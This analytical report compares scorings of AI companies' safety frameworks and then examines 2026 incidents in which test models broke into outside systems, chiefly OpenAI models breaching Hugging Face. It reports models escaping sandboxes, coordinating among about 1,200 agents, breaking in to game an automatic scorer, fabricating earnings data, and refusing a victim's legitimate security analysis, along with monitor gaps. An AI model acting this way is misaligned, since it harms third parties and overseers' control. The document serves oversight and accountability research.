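The most detailed comparison comes from SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates how AI companies manage risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria. The criteria come from an earlier proposal, partly by the same researchers, that adapted practices from nuclear power, aviation and banking. They cover four equally weighted subjects: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance (who decides and who checks).

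A framework scores 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention, 25% if it gives limited information, 50% if it gives decent information with important gaps, and up to 100% for exemplary detail. A firm promise scores higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something. For example, on the criterion for how much harm a company is willing to accept, xAI scored 50% because it gave a figure of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Google DeepMind scored 10% for "heightened risk of severe harm", which it didn't define.

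Two researchers did the first scoring and two others checked it. They published their reasons for all 780 scores, so readers who disagree with a score can see why it was given.

Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. Six other companies had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish a framework but hadn't done so. Scoring them as zero would lower the median to 13.5%.

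Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it matched the highest scorer on each criterion. The table shows the calculation for three made-up companies and three criteria.

| | Weight | Company A | Company B | Company C | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits access to model weights | 50% | 75% | 25% | 10% | 75% |
| Promises an outside audit | 30% | 10% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
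| Says when it would pause | 20% | 0% | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| Weighted total | | 40.5% | 32.5% | 15% | 62.5% |

The ceiling is 0.5 × 75 + 0.3 × 50 + 0.2 × 50 = 62.5%, which is higher than any company's own total. For the 12 real frameworks, the ceiling was 54%, three times the median.

This is good evidence that companies could write much better frameworks, since somebody has already written each part, but weaker evidence that one company could keep all the promises at once. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score came from outside the five leading developers. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 90% for promising yearly outside audits, but such promises may be easier for a company whose models are less capable. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, as the study discloses. Because the ceiling uses the highest of 12 scores for each criterion, one overgenerous score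 can raise it, but one harsh score usually can't lower it.

### What the frameworks have in common

The gap between the ceiling and the median was largest for governance, at 75% versus 20%. Banks have had risk officers and internal auditors for decades, so AI companies could simply copy these roles. The ceiling for risk analysis was only 39%, which suggests that nobody yet knows how to do it well.

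Some companies weakened their frameworks without saying why. In February 2025, xAI's draft promised that outsiders would test its safeguards and that it would notify law enforcement "immediately" in an emergency. By August, xAI had dropped the promise of outside testing and said only that it "may" notify law enforcement. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold partly as doubling the 2020–2024 pace of AI progress, then changed this to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Honest ignorance doesn't easily explain why the wording became less exact. The old number may have been bad, but readers can't tell because Google didn't explain the change. Anthropic explained its much larger revision of February 2026, which came too late to affect its score.

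Almost all the companies' commitments lacked several basic elements. No company scored above 10% on looking for kinds of risk it hadn't already listed, and none reached 25% on defining acceptable risk in a way outsiders could check. The median score for safeguards against losing control of a model was 6%.

Companies also kept a lot of discretion. Most used phrases such as "as appropriate" for major decisions like pausing development, and several measured their own risk against their competitors'. This discretion matters more now that California can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, because a commitment worded with "may" is hard to break.

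Independent oversight was rare. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and all 12 scored zero on promising that outside evaluators could write up their findings without interference.

The frameworks were more concrete on security, though very uneven. Amazon scored 74% for its description of how it protects models, which fills nearly three pages and names specific encryption standards. Microsoft scored 49%, Anthropic and OpenAI 40% each, and Meta 10%. xAI, which wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards", scored zero. Meta did better at setting a goal, scoring 75% for stating how strong its security should be at each level of capability. No company proved in advance that its measures would meet its own goal. Amazon came closest, with 50%, because it uses mathematical methods to verify some of its measures.

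### Promises made at the White House

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Stelling et al., 2025) examines whether 16 companies had acted on the eight commitments they made to the Biden administration from 2023 onwards. The researchers scored the companies on a rubric based on the commitments and gave credit only for publicly disclosed actions.

OpenAI scored 83% and Apple 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, had the six highest scores, all at least 60%. But the average score for protecting model weights was 17%, unusually low compared with the other commitments. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on it, so the other five averaged about 54%.

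A zero here means that the researchers found no public evidence of security measures, so a company that scored zero may still have had them. Some signatories also had few valuable weights to protect. Palantir, for instance, mostly builds products on other companies' models. Still, the companies had publicly promised to invest in protecting weights, and two years later most had given the public no way to check whether they had.

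The researchers fault the commitments as well as the companies. Much of the wording was vague, and nobody set up a system to monitor what the companies did or report it to the public. The White House accord of September 2026 does require an outside auditor.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce risks from advanced AI, relies on expert judgement instead of a detailed rubric. For its *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), staff collected evidence on 37 indicators from public documents and a survey of nine companies. Seven experts then graded each company in six areas, and each expert decided how much weight to give the indicators.

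The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The grades for safety frameworks alone were a B− for Anthropic, a C+ for OpenAI, a C for Google DeepMind and a C− for Meta. The reviewers criticised all four for weakening or dropping earlier promises to pause.

The index has no separate grade for security, so it provides little information about who could steal a model's weights. Its evidence also stops on 3 June 2026, before that summer's incidents. The Institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so a C could mean that all seven experts chose a C or that they disagreed completely. Z.ai and Alibaba haven't published safety frameworks, but each got a D− in that category, largely because of the Chinese rules they operate under. Those grades may be fair given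 the companies' circumstances, but they don't measure the quality of a published framework.

### What METR saw behind the public version

In 2026 the evaluator METR reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports using nonpublic material, so its reviews are the best available test of whether a company's published documents give an accurate picture.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined whether Anthropic's models might cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims that nobody intended. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight main claims to support the company's view that this risk is low. Three are that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that known misbehaviour does little expected harm, and that safeguards would probably limit it.

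METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. This should worry anyone who plans to depend on later models, because that reason weakens as models become more capable. METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

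The reviewers had read an internal version of the report containing examples that Anthropic left out of the public one. Those examples led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who scored only the public report would probably have rated the monitoring too highly.

The review was fairly light, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal report and didn't inspect the systems it describes. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, but it made no redactions, and their conclusions didn't change while the company checked the text.

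METR had much more access for its next review. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, catastrophic risk from AI doing research was low for the models that existed in mid-July, but it was plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Earlier in the year, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had found that the company's previous report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

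METR's greater access didn't mean that the public learned more. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and say where it had relied on redacted material, but readers mostly have to trust METR about the reasons for those conclusions.

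### What the companies reply

Anthropic says it redacted confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. When a House of Commons committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December to provide the missing material. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company is still assessing.

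There is a serious reason to leave evidence out, since a rival can learn some research techniques from a single paragraph, but the missing evidence also matters. White's letter repeats METR's finding that Anthropic's models were probably improving at clearly defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that AI caused most of the acceleration. Under Anthropic's policy, a model counts as "highly capable" if AI doubles the rate of progress, which can lead to compulsory outside review. The company's duties could therefore depend on whether AI caused most or all of the acceleration, and outsiders can't properly check the estimate.

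*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also answered the complaint about weakened promises, defending the changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy as necessary for flexibility. Amodei argues that people should judge the company by what it has given up for safety, including its support for California's SB 53 and its strong safeguards against biological misuse. This is a reasonable objection to scoring documents, because a sacrifice is better evidence of a company's intentions than a well-written promise. But it doesn't help customers who need a written commitment to know what the company will do next year.

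### Why a score may be wrong

Companies could keep good security secret because describing it would help attackers. Secrecy might explain why a developer doesn't say where it puts its decoys or how it detects intruders. It can't explain most of the low governance scores, since a thief gains nothing from learning that a company has an internal auditor. Amazon's three pages also show that a company can describe much of its security without apparent danger. The hidden examples about monitoring that METR read were not reassuring, although people who blame secrecy for low scores usually assume that hidden material is.

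Sometimes the information missing from a framework is public in another document. Stelling and colleagues counted only what each framework contained. Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls separately from its policy in May 2025, so its 40% score for security measures probably understates what it had disclosed.

Raters' priorities also affect the results. In the example with three companies, suppose a rater cares most about pausing and changes the weights to 20% for access, 30% for audits and 50% for pausing. Company A falls from 40.5% to 18% and from first place to last, although nobody has changed a word of its framework. The real reviews differ in a similar way:

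| | Whole framework (Stelling and colleagues) | Security measures in the framework (Stelling and colleagues) | White House commitments | Overall grade (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 40% | At least 60% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | 40% | 83% | C |
| Meta | 21% | 10% | At least 60% | D+ |
| Amazon | 18% | 74% | At least 60% | Not graded |
| xAI | 16% | 0% | Did not sign | F |

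OpenAI scored 83% because it did much of what it had promised in 2023, and 33% because its framework still falls far short of practice in the nuclear industry. A bank that wants to know whether a supplier protects its models needs the security column, not the overall scores, which would put Amazon behind Meta.

A framework can score highly just by being well written, because Stelling and colleagues checked whether it describes a process, not whether the process is any good. If all 65 criteria counted equally, raising ten of them from 0% to 90% would add about 14 points, lifting a typical company from 18% to 32%, close to the top of the table. A lawyer could draft those ten promises in a week, but the company might not keep them. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released its Grok 4 model without the usual report on them.

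Even an honest company may not know that a safeguard has failed. In *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company disclosed that one of its filters against chemical and biological misuse had a gap that it did not notice for 11 months. Nobody could have found the gap by reading the company's policy.

### What an assessor would need to see

An assessor who wants to know why a company scored well or badly needs different access for each possible explanation.

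| Possible explanation | What the assessor would need |
|---|---|
| The company keeps a good control secret | A confidential list of controls, and the right to see any of them working |
| The control doesn't exist | Records from dates the assessor chooses, and private interviews with the staff who would run it |
| The control exists but doesn't work | Permission to attack it, for example by trying to copy weights with only one person's approval |
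| The raters' priorities decided the score | No special access, only the published scores recalculated with other weights |

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it would give six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessors, and would have no veto over publication of their risk analysis (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). The company can still redact confidential information, as it did in November.

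Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to be a meaningful check on it. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with such close ties might have to withdraw from an audit, and that Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. METR's October and November reviews, published after Gyges wrote, were critical enough to weaken the suspicion that METR only says what Anthropic wants. They don't resolve the objection about access, because an assessor that can lose its access has a reason to limit its criticism.

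Outside reviewers need a clear claim to test as well as access. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects that companies don't make standardised safety claims that anyone could clearly prove or disprove, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. She is right about that kind of risk, but much of security is easier to test. For example, the claim that no employee acting alone can copy the model weights is either true or false, and an assessor can test it by trying to copy them.

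Companies could start with a short list of such statements about security and let an assessor publish a pass or fail for each, which would reveal little to a thief. When evidence has to stay secret, a second assessor with the same access could check the first one's conclusions. Britain's AI Security Institute already works with Anthropic on the security of its models, so it could read the redacted parts of METR's report and say publicly whether it agrees.

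## What security incidents show about practice

Security incidents test a company's controls without the permission that outside assessors need. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. The OpenAI case is the best documented, so it allows the closest comparison between what a developer promised and what its staff did.

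### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI was measuring how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model could hack, and had reduced their safeguards so that refusals wouldn't hide what they could do.

OpenAI had several chances to intervene. According to its technical report of 26 August, an internal team noticed in late May that a model was exchanging messages with other models and that models were reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to the hacking test, but the on-call team advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI's account of that day gives no reason for the advice.

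On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that models had taken administrator control of an internal software service. The staff took the service offline, blocked the weaknesses they knew about and told the supplier. But the leaders responsible for the response didn't know how much the models had been communicating, or why it mattered. OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July, and the models were back on the internet the next day.

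By 13 July the models had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack, then announced it on 16 July without knowing whose AI was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alert about OpenAI's own systems led to a proper investigation. OpenAI connected the two events on 20 July and announced its involvement on 21 July.

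The models had also gained deep access to OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of a security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. Least privilege would have kept such secrets out of reach of any test, and this protection matters most in a hacking test. OpenAI's staff reported by 23 July that they had shut down all work with the research model and its relatives, but on 29 July they found another version and had to shut it down too. A company needs to know where every copy of a model is running to guard its weights properly.

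Whether OpenAI reacted quickly depends on which warning you count from. It publicly disclosed the breach two days after the July alert, 24 days after the June alert, and about eight weeks after the first sign in May. Two days is fast, well within the 15 days California allows for reporting a critical safety incident to the state. OpenAI could have stopped the test in June, though it couldn't have disclosed the breach then because it hadn't happened yet.

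*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that staff at Hugging Face, the victim, tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which refused much of the work on safety grounds. The staff switched to an open-weight model from Z.ai, one of the companies that American agencies later accused of distillation. A hospital under attack could meet the same refusals, so it should find out in advance which models will help its security staff.

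### Promises that did not reach the test

OpenAI's framework barely applied to the test. The company had promised to have safeguards in place before releasing a model rated High, but it had promised them during development only for a model rated Critical. It never intended to release the research model, and it did not announce that any model might be rated Critical until 7 August, when it did so for Astra.

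Capability thresholds have a general weakness. A developer has to test a model to learn whether it needs stronger safeguards, so the riskiest test may take place under the weakest rules. A week after its first statement about the breach, OpenAI (2026) said it would take the case to its safety bodies under the Preparedness Framework after it finished investigating. A better rule would treat a model as dangerous until tests show otherwise.

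*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes monitors that OpenAI already used to read the reasoning of many models in training and of most internal coding agents. OpenAI did not run them on these tests. The company says its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to make the monitors better at catching this kind of behaviour, so the result is weaker evidence of how they would handle a new kind.

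Another alert would also not have been enough without a rule about what to do next. The June alert reached people who understood where it came from, and they let the test continue. OpenAI has since told its staff to pause the work after a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

### What the public accounts left out

OpenAI's first statement said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This was true of the alert on 19 July, but readers could easily miss that Hugging Face had caught the intruder first. The statement didn't mention the signs in May and June, perhaps because the investigation had just begun. A week later OpenAI added seven bullet points, while Hugging Face published 23 pages.

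The August report was much more detailed. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that it still omitted the prompt that OpenAI gave the models and contained none of the code or system records that Hugging Face had published. She also notes that it lacked the models' own messages, though OpenAI printed some in its blog post the same day. More importantly, OpenAI wrote in the report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in the blog post it wrote that they "should have".

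METR and Redwood Research investigated separately at OpenAI's request. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages, and that 700 of the agents had joined the attack. They also found that the models broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that it would accept their cheating. OpenAI had first said that the models broke in to steal the test's answers, but the models could already produce those.

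That finding shows how useful outsiders can be, but OpenAI limited what they could examine. According to Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the agreement covered the models' behaviour between 7 and 13 July. It excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards, the extent of the damage, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and repairs. The dates therefore left out the four events an outsider would have examined first to judge the company's conduct: the sign in May, the alert in June, the outage on 4 July and the detection on 19 July.

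The investigators took no payment, but they used an estimated $400,000 of OpenAI credits to run AI models that helped with the analysis. They warned that this could weaken the investigation, according to *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (Perrigo, 2026). They had little choice but to use AI, because one person reading 70,000 messages at 30 seconds each would need about 580 hours, not counting the models' much longer records of their reasoning.

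### Warnings from employees

Two OpenAI employees warned top executives months before the breach that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said that OpenAI added no security measures in response. The New York Times, whose article appears in Business Standard as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), saw messages about the warning and the reply.

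OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that the company takes every security report seriously but needs to improve faster (杨, 2026, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*). The employees' warning is hard to dismiss as hindsight because it was about the monitoring of models under test, which OpenAI later admitted was missing. Still, the employees spoke anonymously, and any large company receives warnings that come to nothing.

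News broke in early October that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety team. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. Korbak says OpenAI told him orally that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). OpenAI says all three broke its rules on handling information, and it did not connect the firings with METR or the breach. Outsiders can't tell who is right. Either way, employees now have a reason to hesitate before telling an outside investigator about a warning sign.

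The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to cut back METR's access. That hasn't happened so far. On 16 November the company announced agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the September pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give outsiders the same access as employees.

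### Anthropic, Meta and Google

Anthropic disclosed four break-ins by Claude models between 30 July and 9 September 2026. The company explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in these cases, but judged that the models had dismissed evidence that their surroundings were real.

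An OpenAI test had a similar fault. OpenAI disclosed that a configuration mistake let its models reach the internet during hacking tests run by Irregular, the security-testing firm that employs three *AI Security Priorities* authors. If specialists can make this mistake, developers should expect it and add a second barrier that doesn't depend on the same settings.

Less is known about the other two developers' incidents. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three. Both developers confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems.

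### Tens of thousands of incidents

Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that by late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had done something an evaluator would consider a problem. The figure comes from unnamed sources and includes failed attempts. In some cases the companies were trying to make the models misbehave. Most incidents caused no known real-world harm.

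A large number of incidents can come from a low rate. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in only 1.5% of runs, even though the company had designed the task so that nothing else would work. A developer that ran a million such tests would record 15,000 attempts. The count therefore shows how much the companies' staff have to sort through, not that the models are out of control. It also doesn't measure severity, since the breach of Hugging Face would count as only one incident.

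Far fewer cases have become public. METR had documented 44, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. If the true number were 20,000, METR would have documented about one in 450, although it may define an incident more strictly.

Disclosure can also come late. On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six more cases, the earliest from October 2025. In one, a model searched for other people's leaked keys and then made up earnings data when it couldn't find the real figures. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company has now set itself deadlines of six working days for simple cases and 12 for those that need a minor investigation. Complex cases, which usually involve other organisations, have no fixed deadline, so the cases that matter most to a utility or hospital would be the slowest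 to appear.

### Ordinary failures

Many failures at AI companies are ordinary security lapses unrelated to a model's behaviour. In January 2025 the security firm Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet, with more than a million log entries that included chats and secret keys. That spring an xAI employee left a key to the company's private models on a public website, and the key still worked almost two months after a security firm had warned him. Wiz reported in November 2025 that 65% of 50 leading private AI companies had leaked working credentials in public code. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code in a routine release and blamed human error.

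Independent researchers told The New York Times that they had found flaws at OpenAI that let them read employees' internal messages, and others that could have exposed source code and users' chats. They said the company at first disregarded their reports. OpenAI says it acts on such reports immediately.

Outside software and services have also caused security incidents. In August 2025 attackers stole access tokens from Drift, an AI chat service for sales teams, and used them to take customer records from hundreds of companies. A month earlier, someone had inserted an instruction to delete users' files into Amazon's AI coding assistant, and Amazon distributed it in an official update. Amazon said that no customers lost anything. Daily Security Review's *Fake OpenAI Repo Trended on Hugging Face Before Malware Found* describes a malicious project that posed as OpenAI's work and trended on the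 site before anyone found the malware. Mixpanel also leaked OpenAI customers' details.

The most expensive case happened at a company that uses AI but doesn't sell it. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record. Futurism reports that Binance's investigation described months of preparation, in which the attackers used sham job interviews and hijacked an AI tool. The security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that the tool belonged to Binance and that the attackers needed no AI for the other steps. If he is right, better misuse safeguards at AI developers would have made little difference. Binance decided what its tool could access, as any bank or utility does when it connects an agent to its systems.

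### Which controls failed

| Case | Control that failed | Did a published framework cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models at Hugging Face | Isolation, monitoring of tests, a rule for stopping them | Barely: OpenAI's covered release, and development only for Critical models |
| Anthropic's four cases | Network settings during tests | Barely: Anthropic's security standard protects the weights from thieves, not other companies from the model |
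| Meta's and Google's cases | Isolation of tests | Barely: both frameworks deal mainly with release and theft |
| Leaked keys, code and databases | Storage of secrets, checks before publication | Yes, in ordinary security standards |
| Drift, Amazon's assistant, the fake OpenAI project | Checks on outside software and what it can access | Yes, in ordinary security standards |
| Binance | Probably limits on what the AI tool could do | Yes, in ordinary standards and OWASP's lists, but not in developers' frameworks |

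Developers' frameworks hardly addressed the new kind of failure, in which a model under test attacks somebody else, and new rules could fill that gap. The older kinds of failure happened because people did not follow ordinary standards that had covered them for years, so preventing them requires enforcement or stronger incentives.

### Did the system correct itself?

Critics conclude that the commitments didn't govern what companies did when a deadline was close. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, blames greed, wants OpenAI's management replaced, and thinks its board should be liable if it does nothing. Part of this criticism fits the two employees' account, in which the executives gave the release schedule as their reason. The decision to restart the tests two days after finding that models had seized an internal service also supports it.

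OpenAI's defenders point to its response. OpenAI told the public within two days of the alert, stopped using the research model altogether, delayed other work and let outsiders read the models' reasoning. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's cooperation, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*. The day before it admitted the breach, OpenAI had described a separate case in which it paused a model that had escaped a test and posted to a public website. When another research model reached the internet in September, the monitors detected it and OpenAI paused training again.

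The critics have the better case up to 19 July. After that the defenders do, because OpenAI's behaviour improved, though only after another company had suffered the damage. Its first attempt at correction, in early July, had failed within about a day. Correcting a problem only after it has caused damage is more serious for infrastructure than for a website. Hugging Face could replace its stolen credentials and rebuild its servers, but a water utility may not be able to undo the harm if a model interferes with its pumps.

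It also isn't clear how much of the improvement was voluntary. OpenAI's own systems raised the alert, so the company might have found the breach without Hugging Face's announcement. But by then Hugging Face had made the attack public and was looking for the culprit, so staying silent would have been very risky. A fairer test would be an incident that nobody outside the company could have discovered. The six cases from September come closer to that, and OpenAI did publish them, although it was under intense scrutiny by then.

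### Incidents that nobody discloses

These judgements rest on incidents that someone chose to disclose or a journalist uncovered, so a careful developer can look worse than a careless one. Suppose one developer has 100 incidents a year, detects 80 and publishes all 80. Another has 400, detects 40 and publishes all 40. The second appears to have half as many incidents as the first, although it has four times as many.

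Mandatory reporting would help, but only if it covers tests. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran cited the Hugging Face breach as an example when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would require reports only of certain serious events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The breach happened during a structured test, so OpenAI could argue that the bill wouldn't require it to report the breach.

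A more useful law would require a report whenever a model reaches an outside system or takes administrator control without permission, even if it causes no harm. Each report would give the dates of the first sign, the first alert, the decision to continue or stop, and the notice to anyone affected, along with the job title of the person who made the decision. Developers would also publish how many tests they ran and what share they monitored, since a count of incidents is hard to interpret without those figures. Aviation has a precedent for reporting near misses. American pilots have reported them confidentially to NASA since 1976, and NASA removes their names before it shares the lessons.

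Regulators could estimate how many incidents a company misses by having two teams search the same month of records separately. Suppose the first team finds 60 incidents, the second finds 50, and 30 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's incidents, so it probably found about half of all incidents, which puts the total at about 100 (60 × 50 ÷ 30). The teams found 80 between them, so they missed about 20. If both teams use similar monitors, they will tend to miss the same incidents and the estimate will be too low, so one team should come from outside the company and use different methods.

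After a year or two, these reports could show which reading is right. The defenders' view would be much stronger if staff usually stopped a test soon after the first sign of a problem, and outsiders with access to the records confirmed it. If the reports keep describing cases where someone noticed a problem and work continued because a release was due, the critics would be right that the commitments don't control what the companies do. METR wants outside experts to lead or review investigations of the worst cases, and to be able to run the models involved and examine their training data. Some evidence about the Hugging Face breach may come out anyway, because Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI.
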